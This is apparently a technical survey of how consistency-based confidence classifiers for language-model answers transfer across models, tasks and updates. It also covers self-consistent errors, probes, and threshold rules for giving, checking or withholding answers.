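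Under label shift, if a classifier is calibrated on the old task, its ECE on the new one cannot exceed the difference between the two base rates, apart from sampling noise. A larger ECE means that something other than the base rate has changed.

### A new language model

Hoche and colleagues tested every pairing of four language models on VQARAD. The table's rows show the training model, and its columns show the tested model. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the ECE.

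| Trained on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | llava-mistral-7b | idefics2-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.730, 0.060 | 0.700, 0.352 | 0.754, 0.455 | 0.526, 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.730, 0.130 | 0.770, 0.060 | 0.754, 0.199 | 0.636, 0.069 |
| llava-mistral-7b | 0.729, 0.486 | 0.727, 0.473 | 0.758, 0.442 | 0.518, 0.443 |
| idefics2-8b | 0.724, 0.255 | 0.684, 0.345 | 0.721, 0.169 | 0.750, 0.278 |

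For the first three tested models, the ranking mostly carried over, with a loss of at most 0.09, but it failed on idefics2's answers. Two of the three transferred classifiers scored 0.518 and 0.526 on them, indistinguishable from chance with 500 test questions, while a classifier trained on idefics2 scored 0.750. The idefics2 classifier still did reasonably well on the other models' answers. The paper calls the losses from transfer slight and does not explain the failure on idefics2.

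The ECEs on VQARAD are hard to interpret. The classifier trained on llava had an ECE of 0.486 on Qwen's answers, but transfer cannot explain most of that, because its ECE on llava's own answers was 0.442. On idefics2's answers, the classifier trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an ECE of 0.069, while the one trained on idefics2 had an ECE of 0.278. A classifier should be better calibrated on the model it was trained on, so this result adds to the doubts about how the researchers calculated ECE.

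The comparison is clearer on CIFAR10, where the models name what a picture shows, because three of the four classifiers were well calibrated on the model they were trained on. When classifiers were tested on a different model, the average AUROC over the twelve pairings was 0.863, compared with 0.882 when they were tested on the model they were trained on. The average ECE was 0.254, compared with 0.036. In all twelve pairings, the ECE was higher than that of the classifier trained on the model being tested.

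Differences in base rates alone probably don't explain the calibration errors on CIFAR10. The classifier trained on Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an ECE of 0.007 on that model and 0.436 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If label shift were the only cause, the two models' accuracies would have to differ by roughly 43 percentage points, which is a large gap for models of the same family sorting images into ten classes.

Li and colleagues' graph network lost less performance when applied to a new language model. When trained on Llama 3's answers to TriviaQA and tested on Vicuna's, it had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.07. A network trained on Vicuna's answers had an AUROC of 0.816 and an ECE of 0.028.

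Pedapati and colleagues ran the broadest test of ranking, applying each of their logistic regressions to the other language models on the same dataset. With four question-answering datasets and four models, there were 48 pairings. On average, AUROC was only 0.02 lower than for a regression trained on the tested model. The largest loss was 0.08, for a regression trained on Llama 2 and tested on Flan-UL2 with CoQA. In 45 of the 48 cases, the transferred regression beat the best score that needs no training.

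A classifier trained on one language model's answers can work on another's partly because the regressions for different models on the same dataset relied on similar features. If one feature dominates, as agreement among answers to reordered passages did on SQuAD, the classifier ranks answers in nearly the same order whichever model it was trained on.

The summarization results show the same pattern. On one set of news articles, the regression trained on BART had an AUROC of 0.57 on BART's summaries and 0.77 on Pegasus's summaries. The regression trained on Pegasus also had an AUROC of 0.77 on Pegasus's summaries. The AUROC depended on which model wrote the summaries, and hardly at all on which model supplied the training labels.

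Pedapati and colleagues suggest that a single "universal" confidence model might serve many language models on a given dataset. They report AUROC and AUARC for transfer but not ECE, so their results support the suggestion only for ranking answers. GPT-4 and Mistral are unlikely to be right equally often, so a regression fitted to one would likely give the wrong probabilities for the other. In Ding's audit, the error rate at the same level of agreement differed greatly even within the GPT-4.1 family.

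### A new task

Li and colleagues also applied the network they trained on Llama 3's answers to TriviaQA to other datasets. The table compares it with networks trained on the same dataset and language model used for testing.

| Tested on | AUROC, trained there | AUROC, transferred | ECE, trained there | ECE, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama 3 | 0.768 | 0.77 | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3 | 0.732 | 0.66 | 0.037 | 0.16 |
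| CoQA, Vicuna | 0.754 | 0.73 | 0.032 | 0.10 |

The classifier ranked answers as well on CoQA as on TriviaQA, even though CoQA supplies a passage and TriviaQA does not, but its ECE was six times as high. It did worse on both measures on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, so false answers are especially likely to agree, and label shift is a poor assumption. The researchers also labelled the answers differently, using ROUGE for TriviaQA and GPT-4 for TruthfulQA. In the last row, both the task and the language model change, and the ECE is higher than when only the task changes (0.077) or only the model changes (0.07).

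Leaving out the text of the answers seems to have helped. APRICOT, which reads the text, kept most of its AUROC when only the language model changed. It scored 0.76 on Vicuna's TriviaQA answers, compared with 0.783 when trained on them. When the task changed, its AUROC fell from 0.751 to 0.59 on CoQA and from 0.657 to 0.54 on TruthfulQA. Knowing which trivia questions are hard helps predict whether any model's answers to them are true, but it is little help with questions about a passage.

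The network's advantage over the untrained graph score is less certain. In the transfer test, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.53 for that score on Vicuna's TriviaQA answers, after Platt scaling fitted on TriviaQA. In their main results, the same score has an AUROC of 0.792. Platt scaling would leave that at 0.792, or turn it into 0.208 if the slope were negative, so one of the figures must be wrong or refer to a different score. If the main results are right, the transferred network's AUROC is between 0.007 lower than the untrained score's (on TruthfulQA) and 0.034 higher (on Vicuna's CoQA answers). Someone with no labels for a new task could then use the untrained score and rank answers almost as well.

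Ezzati and colleagues changed only the dataset, keeping the same language model and form of question. Their classifier judges yes-or-no answers about images. They trained it on one of two benchmarks, AMBER and PhD, and tested it on the other.

| Language model | AMBER: trained there | AMBER: trained on PhD | PhD: trained there | PhD: trained on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.780 | 0.734 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
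| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.845 | 0.805 | 0.791 | 0.678 |
| InternVL | 0.813 | 0.777 | 0.723 | 0.695 |

Transfer lowered AUROC in all six cases. With about 400 test questions, only the drop from 0.791 to 0.678 is clearly too large to be due to chance. That drop is large given how similar the method's inputs were on both benchmarks.

The study doesn't report ECE for these tests, but judging by its accuracy figures, the probabilities may have shifted. For Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER, AUROC fell by 0.04 while the share of correct verdicts fell from 86% to 77%. A verdict depends on whether the probability is above or below a cut-off, so accuracy can drop sharply when all the probabilities move up or down together.

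### From images to text

Hoche and colleagues describe four of their tests as transfer between text and images. In each test, the task and the language model also changed. Llama-3.1-8B answered the text questions, and other models answered the questions about images.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, trained there | AUROC, transferred | ECE, trained there | ECE, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
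| TriviaQA | CIFAR10 | 0.830 | 0.775 | 0.010 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR10 | TriviaQA | 0.870 | 0.616 | 0.139 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA | OKVQA | 0.753 | 0.679 | 0.150 | 0.194 |
| OKVQA | TriviaQA | 0.870 | 0.818 | 0.139 | 0.237 |

A classifier trained on TriviaQA lost 0.055 in AUROC on CIFAR10's images, while one trained on CIFAR10 lost 0.254 on TriviaQA. The researchers think this is because CIFAR10 has only ten classes and so offers few patterns of agreement to learn from, whereas trivia answers vary far more.

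The Gaussian process may make this worse. With the researchers' Matérn kernel at a length scale of 1, the scores of a 12–8 split and a 10–10 split have a correlation of only 0.04 if the encoder is perfect. A training label therefore affects only very similar patterns, and an unfamiliar pattern gets a probability near 0.5. If 17 of 20 trivia answers agree in a way that never occurred with CIFAR10, the classifier ranks that pattern below a familiar one with a probability of 0.6, even if the trivia answers are more likely to be true. Logistic regression does not fall back to 0.5 for unfamiliar patterns. This may be one reason the regressions of Pedapati and colleagues transferred more reliably, although they were never applied to a new dataset.

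OKVQA is closer to trivia because its questions about images require outside knowledge, and the classifier trained on it scored 0.818 on TriviaQA. The paper counts this as a success, but a transferred classifier is worth using only if it beats methods that need no labels. Two such methods scored higher on the same answers, semantic entropy with 0.821 and kernel language entropy with 0.860.

None of these tests isolates the effect of using images instead of text. Qwen2.5-VL also answers questions without images, so a researcher could run it on both TriviaQA and OKVQA to keep the language model the same. For a stricter test, the researcher could ask each question twice, once with a picture and once with a written description of it.

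### Reusing a recalibration map

A user could try to transfer only the final step, the curve that turns a score into a probability. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested this on mathematical word problems. Their score was the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its final answer, so the results apply to consistency scores only by analogy. They fitted isotonic regression and a form of Platt scaling on one combination of model and dataset, then applied each fitted curve unchanged to another.

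Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% of the problems in GSM8K and 35% of those in the harder GSMHard. Qwen3-4B solved 94% and 70%. The transferred ECEs in the table are the raw values plus the reported changes.

| Fitted on | Used on | Raw ECE | Transferred isotonic | Transferred Platt | Isotonic fitted there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 |
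| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 | 0.056 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 | 0.064 |

Curves fitted on GSM8K, the easier dataset, improved calibration on GSMHard, but curves fitted on GSMHard usually made calibration worse on GSM8K. The raw scores were too high on both datasets. A curve fitted on GSM8K lowers them a little, which helps on GSMHard but is not nearly enough. A curve fitted on GSMHard lowers them much more, because the model gets most of those problems wrong, and the resulting scores are far too low for GSM8K.

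Transfer between the two models was also uneven. Qwen's curve for GSMHard worked almost as well on Llama as one fitted to Llama itself, but its curve for GSM8K was very badly calibrated on Llama. This is probably because Qwen's scores were almost all close to 1 and Llama's were slightly lower, so Qwen's curves would assign low probabilities to Llama's answers even when their scores were ordinary for Llama. Low probabilities were appropriate on GSMHard, where most of Llama's answers were false, but not on GSM8K, where most were true. Platt scaling's ECE of 0.824 on GSM8K equals Llama's accuracy there, as it would if nearly every predicted probability were close to zero.

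A classifier trained on one model's consistency features could misjudge another model's answers. If the first model usually gives the same answer in 19 of 20 samples, the classifier will treat a 15–5 split as a sign that the answer is false. But a 15–5 split may be typical of true answers from a model whose samples vary more.

Ma and colleagues also studied two models trained to reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B-Thinking and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but did not include them in the transfer tests. Qwen3-8B-Thinking's scores were so close to 1 that their ECE matched its error rate. On GSMHard, for example, it solved 81% of the problems and the ECE was 0.190. Isotonic regression fitted to the same dataset reduced the ECE to 0.034. Giving every answer a probability of 0.81 would make the ECE about as low, so the reduction does not show that the recalibrated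 scores distinguish true answers from false ones.

All the models in these transfer tests are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model gets more answers right, so a classifier trained on an older model will tend to give probabilities that are too low. The probabilities can instead be too high if the newer model also repeats its false answers more consistently.

### After a model update

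An update changes the language model while the task stays the same. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They used three open models, which were two sizes of Olmo 3 and Marin 8B.

A good AUROC after an update can be misleading. One control experiment used an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers to score a later checkpoint's answers to the same questions. These estimates do not depend on the new answers, yet their AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.83 and 0.85. Questions that are easy or hard for one checkpoint tend to stay that way for a later one, so the old estimates still rank most of the answers correctly.

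The researchers therefore also tested the estimates on questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another incorrectly. The recycled estimates had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these questions. A better estimator assigns higher confidence to the correct checkpoint's answer.

Self-consistency, the probability that a model gives to all wordings of its leading answer, requires no training on labels. For Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!* questions, its AUROC over all questions was 0.886, close to the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the new checkpoints. On the questions where the checkpoints differed, its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.825 for the trained estimator. Across the three models and two datasets, self-consistency was higher for the correct checkpoint in 63% to 68% of cases, counting ties as half and weighting improvements and setbacks equally.

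Agreement among sampled answers reflects changes in a model's knowledge to some extent, provided that the user samples new answers after each model update. Reusing stored estimates for common questions would save calls to the model, but the estimates would be out of date for any answers that the update changed.

The study built its trained estimators differently, by fine-tuning the language model to state its confidence. For the smaller Olmo model on TriviaQA, an estimator trained on a checkpoint 10% of the way through the model's training had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, compared with 0.885 for one trained on the finished model itself. An estimator trained on the finished model had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the early checkpoint, compared with 0.860 for one trained on that checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that signals present early in training tend to persist, while signals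 that develop later are absent from early checkpoints. A classifier that uses only the sampled text does not depend on internal signals, so it may not show the same asymmetry.

For Marin 8B on TriviaQA, training on several checkpoints at once also raised AUROC on later checkpoints from 0.783 to 0.834, and from 0.642 to 0.806 on the questions where checkpoints differed. Someone who expects frequent model updates could similarly train a consistency-based classifier on answers from several versions, though the study did not test this.

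### What to do in a new setting

The results suggest checking the ranking before correcting the probabilities, because recalibration cannot fix a poor ranking. The following procedure needs about 200 labelled questions.

1. **Keep the method fixed.** Use the same number of sampled answers, temperature and encoder as in training. Before labelling anything, compare the features with those of the training questions. With a Gaussian process, unusually large standard deviations are a warning that the new patterns are unfamiliar.

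2. **Label a random sample.** Label the answer that users will see, with the rule that will define truth from then on. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing more questions that the model gets wrong, since errors are the scarce part of the data. Such a sample has the wrong base rate, so its probabilities need the base-rate correction afterwards.

3. **Check the ranking.** Compute the AUROC of the transferred classifier and of an untrained score, such as semantic entropy, on the same answers. With 200 labels, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03. That is enough to detect a collapse like the one on idefics2, but not a loss of 0.02.

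4. **If the ranking holds, recalibrate.** The simplest method adds one constant to the log-odds of every estimate, chosen so that the average probability equals the share of true answers in the sample. This corrects for the base rate without requiring the old one. Platt scaling also adjusts how extreme the probabilities are. Ma and colleagues often saw large improvements with only 50 labels. To test the result without more labels, fit the correction on four fifths of the sample, check it on the rest, and rotate.

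5. **If the ranking fails, replace the classifier.** When the untrained score ranks better, recalibrate that score instead, and retrain once several hundred labels are available. If the untrained score is also close to 0.5, agreement says little about truth on this task, and new labels for the same features are unlikely to help.

6. **Repeat the check after every model update.** The questions and reference answers can stay the same, but the answers and their labels must be new. Look separately at the questions where the old and new models differ in correctness, since the overall AUROC can hide a failure there.

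## False answers that the model gives every time

A classifier that uses only consistency features gives the same probability to any two questions with the same features. If all 20 sampled answers have the same meaning and the encoder is perfect, the eigenvalue spectrum is 20 followed by 19 zeros, whether the answer is true or false. More training data or a better classifier cannot separate the two cases. With real encoders, differences in wording change the spectrum slightly, but these changes are weak evidence of whether the answer is true.

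Suppose a model is sampled repeatedly on 600 questions and, for each question, gives the same answer every time. Of these answers, 540 are true and 60 are false. Based on consistency alone, the best estimate of the probability that any one of them is true is 0.90. This estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the false answers from the true ones. A user who raises the threshold for accepting answers from 0.90 to 0.95 to reject the 60 false answers also rejects the 540 true ones.

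Such errors also limit the AUROC. Suppose 160 of the other 400 answers are true, and the classifier ranks them above the 240 false ones but below the unanimous answers. The set has 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a true and a false answer. The classifier gives both answers the same score in 32,400 pairs and ranks the false answer higher in 9,600, so its AUROC is 0.88 even though it ranks the 400 without error.

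Drawing more samples helps detect a false answer only if the model sometimes gives a different one. If the false answer has a probability of 0.97, 20 samples all agree 54% of the time, and 50 samples all agree 22% of the time. But samples disagree just as often when a true answer has the same probability, so the extra samples help only if false answers tend to have lower probabilities than true ones.

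### How common these errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call false answers that a model gives every time self-consistent errors. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is false and 15 more answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with one to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

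The low temperature makes the definition easier to meet. If a question has only two possible answers and the model gives one of them with probability 0.80 at temperature 1.0, it gives that answer with probability 0.94 at temperature 0.5. The chance of getting that answer 15 times out of 15 then rises from 4% to 40%.

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.461 when all the false answers were self-consistent errors, and 0.882 when they were all inconsistent errors. The first figure follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. If every such error has an entropy of zero, a true answer can at best tie with it, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. The frequency of these errors is more informative than this AUROC.

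Three studies measured how often newer models are wrong when their answers agree. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked two models questions from finance exams and company reports, and compared each answer with the answers to three altered versions of the question. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared 12 answers to each question about legal documents. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, asked 1,700 difficult exam questions with the options in eight different orders.

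| Study | Models | Answers compared | False when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 6% |
| *Same Scores, Different Decisions* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 8% |
| *Same Scores, Different Decisions* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 14% |
| Song and colleagues | six, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8 | 18–22% |

The rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, and some are based on few cases. The 8% for Claude Sonnet 5 comes from six errors among 76 unanimous answers, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 16%.

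In the finance study, 5.8% of the consistent answers and 34% of the inconsistent ones were false, compared with 8.7% overall. Consistency therefore helped predict whether an answer was true, but 60% of the false answers were consistent, because 90% of all answers were. Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of these consistent errors were identical in every version, although their results for a stricter threshold imply about 96%. The study compared only four answers at a time, so some of these errors would probably not stay consistent across 20 samples. An answer with a probability of 0.8 appears in all of four samples 41% of the time and in all of 20 samples about 1% of the time.

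When a model is nearly always right, almost all of its remaining errors may be repeated ones. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten past law-school admission tests. The models answered 98% to 99% of the questions correctly and typically repeated their few errors in all five samples.

On multiple-choice questions, some of the agreement comes from the model's preference for certain positions in the list of options. Ding reordered the options of 48 graduate-level questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for only 35%. Reordering the options can therefore expose errors that repeating the same prompt would miss. It does not expose all of them, since the unanimous errors Song and colleagues found persisted across eight orders.

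### Why errors repeat

Tan and colleagues suspect that self-consistent errors come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they did not test this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested another possible cause, the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. Qwen3 can answer with or without this reasoning using the same weights, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of the reasoning.

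Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

*C* = Σ<sub>a</sub> *n*<sub>a</sub>(*n*<sub>a</sub> − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*<sub>a</sub> the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. If five answers are wrong and four of them agree, *C* is 12/20 = 0.60. Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.13. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence lies in the pattern. The pattern also held when Althoubi looked only at problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

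Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. With reasoning, agreement was somewhat worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC for the smaller model was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without it.

### Prompt multiplicity

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) argue that hallucination detectors track consistency rather than correctness. They study prompt multiplicity, where equivalent prompts give a model about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. For example, Llama-2-13B-Chat answered about 35% of the medical questions in Med-HALT correctly whatever the order of the options, but its answer depended on that order for 61% of the questions.

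Errors on Med-HALT mostly varied with the prompt, as guesses would, while most errors on TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions, stayed the same across prompts. A consistency-based classifier should therefore miss more of the errors on TruthfulQA, even if a model is equally accurate on both datasets.

Ganesh and colleagues computed four detection scores for 16 models on three datasets. They compared each model's average score for correct and incorrect answers, and then for answers that were stable and unstable across prompts. The difference was statistically significant between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and dataset, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA.

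These results support a weaker claim than "consistency, not correctness", since half of the tests showed a difference in correctness. Statistical significance across 16 averages is also weak evidence of how well a score ranks individual answers, as the researchers acknowledge. Li and colleagues' graph network ranked answers well above chance on TruthfulQA, so agreement is of some use there. The 16 models were also fairly old and small, with at most 30 billion parameters.

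### True answers that vary

The opposite mistake is to give a low probability to a true answer because the other samples differ from it. In the finance study, 7% of all answers were inconsistent but true, and 3.5% were inconsistent and false. If a user discarded every inconsistent answer, two thirds of the discarded answers would be true.

Some of this variation comes from answers that don't conflict, as when an encoder rates two wordings of the same fact as different or a question has several right answers. If a model reaches the same conclusion through different reasoning, comparing only the final answers helps.

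Lucky guesses are harder to deal with, because a guess that happens to be right looks just like one that is wrong. Althoubi calculates the resulting limit for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model reliably answers a share *K* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With a chance rate of *c* and an overall accuracy of *a*,

*K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, so *K* is 0.18 and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. At best, a score computed from the model's output ranks the other 47% above every false answer and ties the lucky guesses with the false answers. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735. Agreement's AUROC was 0.605, which looks less poor when compared with that limit than with 1.

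Ganesh and colleagues say that an answer that changes with the prompt deserves the same caution whether it is correct or false. That makes sense when auditing a model, since another user's prompt may produce a false answer. But a user who already has an answer needs to know how likely it is to be true. In the finance study, that probability was about 0.66 for inconsistent answers.

### Asking about the opposite

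One remedy is to ask questions that a false answer is less likely to survive than a true one. Ezzati and colleagues do this for yes-or-no questions about images. A small language model turns a question such as "Is there a cat in the image?" into a statement ("There is a cat in the image") and its negation ("There is no cat in the image"). The model under test then judges four groups of inputs true or false:

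- the statement, with altered copies of the image
- the negation, with altered copies of the image
- rewordings of the statement, with the original image
- rewordings of the negation, with the original image.

Each group provides two features: the share of judgements that fit the model's original answer, and the share of pairs of judgements that agree with each other. The differences in the first feature between every two groups add six more, for a total of 14.

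Suppose the model's original answer is yes, and it accepts "There is a cat" for all ten altered images. It also accepts "There is no cat" for eight of them. The first set of answers scores 1.0 for consistency with the original answer, and the second scores 0.2. Repeating the original question would not reveal this contradiction.

The researchers used validation data to pick the best of eight types of classifier, then compared it with 12 other detection methods on two benchmarks. The table gives AUROCs.

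| Language model | AMBER: 14 features | AMBER: best rival | PhD: 14 features | PhD: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.633 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.791 | 0.745 |
| InternVL | 0.813 | 0.705 | 0.723 | 0.690 |

The method has the highest AUROC in five of the six cases. For InstructBLIP on PhD, six of the rivals beat it.

Removing either the statements or the negations lowered AUROC in all six cases. Removing the negations lowered it by 0.03 to 0.11, but this overstates how much they help, because it also halved the number of calls to the model. On AMBER, a smaller version with both statements and negations used 14 calls, and the version without negations used about 15. The smaller version's AUROC was 0.09 higher for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.02 higher for InstructBLIP, and practically the same for InternVL, so with a similar number of calls, the negations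 clearly helped only one of the three models.

Another ablation removed the six differences between groups. For InstructBLIP on AMBER, AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.625, although the differences add no information to the other eight features. The drop therefore shows how much the result depends on giving the classifier its features in a convenient form.

The method reduces the number of indistinguishable answers but does not eliminate them. A model that consistently mistakes a dog for a cat will accept every version of the statement that the animal is a cat and reject every version of the negation, so its features will match those of a model shown a real cat. Ezzati and colleagues do not report separately how well the method detects such errors. The method also works only for yes-or-no questions, and in all four groups the model judges the statements against an image.

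### Asking a second model

A second language model can expose an error that the first one always repeats, provided it does not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made self-consistent errors.

In the example with 600 unanimous answers, suppose the second model agrees with 460 of the 540 true answers and six of the 60 false ones. The estimated probability that an answer is true, which was 0.90 for all 600, is then 0.99 where the models agree and 0.60 where they disagree. If the second model instead repeats 36 of the false answers, the estimates are 0.93 and 0.77, so comparing the two models helps much less.

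Several other studies found that models share many of their errors:

- In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times the number of shared errors expected if the models failed independently.
- Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison rests on 12 to 15 questions.
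- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

These were mostly multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong options, so models can pick the same one by chance. Tan and colleagues' open-ended questions allow many more wrong answers, which may partly explain the low overlap.

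The choice of the second model also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on GPQA Diamond. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. A second model from a different developer is therefore safer, but two very accurate models may still share many errors.

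Whichever second model is used, its agreement with the first works better as another feature for the classifier than as a vote. Training the classifier on labeled answers shows how well agreement with that particular model predicts that an answer is true, taking into account the errors the two models share.

### Probing hidden states

Another option is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's hidden states, which can differ between two equally consistent answers. Tan and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the last token and compared them with methods that need less access to the model. The table gives AUROCs averaged over their four models and two datasets.

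| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| The model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Every method does worse on self-consistent errors, but the probes still detect many of them. Part of their advantage comes from training on labelled examples of this kind of error, whereas the first three methods are not trained.

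The second model only has to read the question and the first model's answer once, and the probe uses the resulting hidden states. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the states of Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, and one on the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.813. A user who can see only the first model's text could therefore run an open model on the answers and add its probe's output to the consistency features. This is less certain to work for the leading models of 2026, because a small open model may be unable to detect their remaining errors.

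*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's internal signals with its verdict on its own answer. One detector estimates whether the answer is true, and another estimates whether the verdict is correct. The verdict is correct if it is "yes" and the answer is true, or if it is "no" and the answer is false. Training penalizes the detectors when their estimates break this rule, so each learns from the other. Only the first detector is needed after training, but it requires access to the internal states of the model that wrote the answer.

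Any of these additions needs labelled examples of the errors it is meant to catch. In the example of 1,000 questions, only 6% of the answers are both unanimous and false, so a sample of 200 labelled questions would contain about 12 such answers.

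## Deciding when to give, withhold or check an answer

Suppose a true answer gains the user *b*, a false one costs *c*, and withholding the answer gains and costs nothing. If the answer has probability *p* of being true, giving it gains on average

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is positive when *p* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*), so the user should give the answer when *p* is above that threshold. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 0.9.

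Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the same rule in the instructions of language model tests. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points for *t* = 0.9. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow such an instruction without an outside program to apply the threshold.

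The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate near the threshold. Suppose answers rated 0.9 are true only 75% of the time. Giving such an answer scores 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 on average, although the user expected to break even. Errors far from the threshold do no harm, because if an answer rated 0.5 has a true probability of 0.3, the user withholds it either way.

The standard deviation from a Gaussian process does not change this decision, because the average gain depends only on the average probability. It can still show where more labels might help. Hoche and colleagues flag estimates close to 0.5, but a user with a threshold of 0.9 should look for uncertain estimates close to 0.9.

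Often the user can also check an answer. Suppose a check always reveals whether the answer is true but reduces the user's gain by *k*, and the user withholds answers found to be false. Checking then gains *pb* − *k* on average, which is better than withholding when *p* is above *k*/*b*. Giving the answer unchecked is better than checking when *p* is above 1 − *k*/*c*. If *k* is 0.45 in the example, the user should withhold answers rated below 0.45, check those between 0.45 and 0.95, and give the rest unchecked. Checking an answer rated 0.9 gains 0.45 on average, while giving it unchecked gains nothing.

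### Answering fewer questions to be right more often

Researchers call withholding an answer "abstention" and the share of questions answered "coverage". A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is good, raises the accuracy of the answers given. The table shows this trade-off for the invented test of 1,000 questions from the discussion of reliability diagrams. It adds one bin of answers at a time, starting with the highest stated probabilities, and gives the total gain under two different penalties for a false answer, with *b* = 1.

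| Lowest stated probability given | Coverage | Share true | Gain if *c* = 1 | Gain if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.78 | 140 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 200 | −100 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.64 | 192 | −316 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.59 | 150 | −550 |
| 0.0 | 100% | 0.52 | 48 | −904 |

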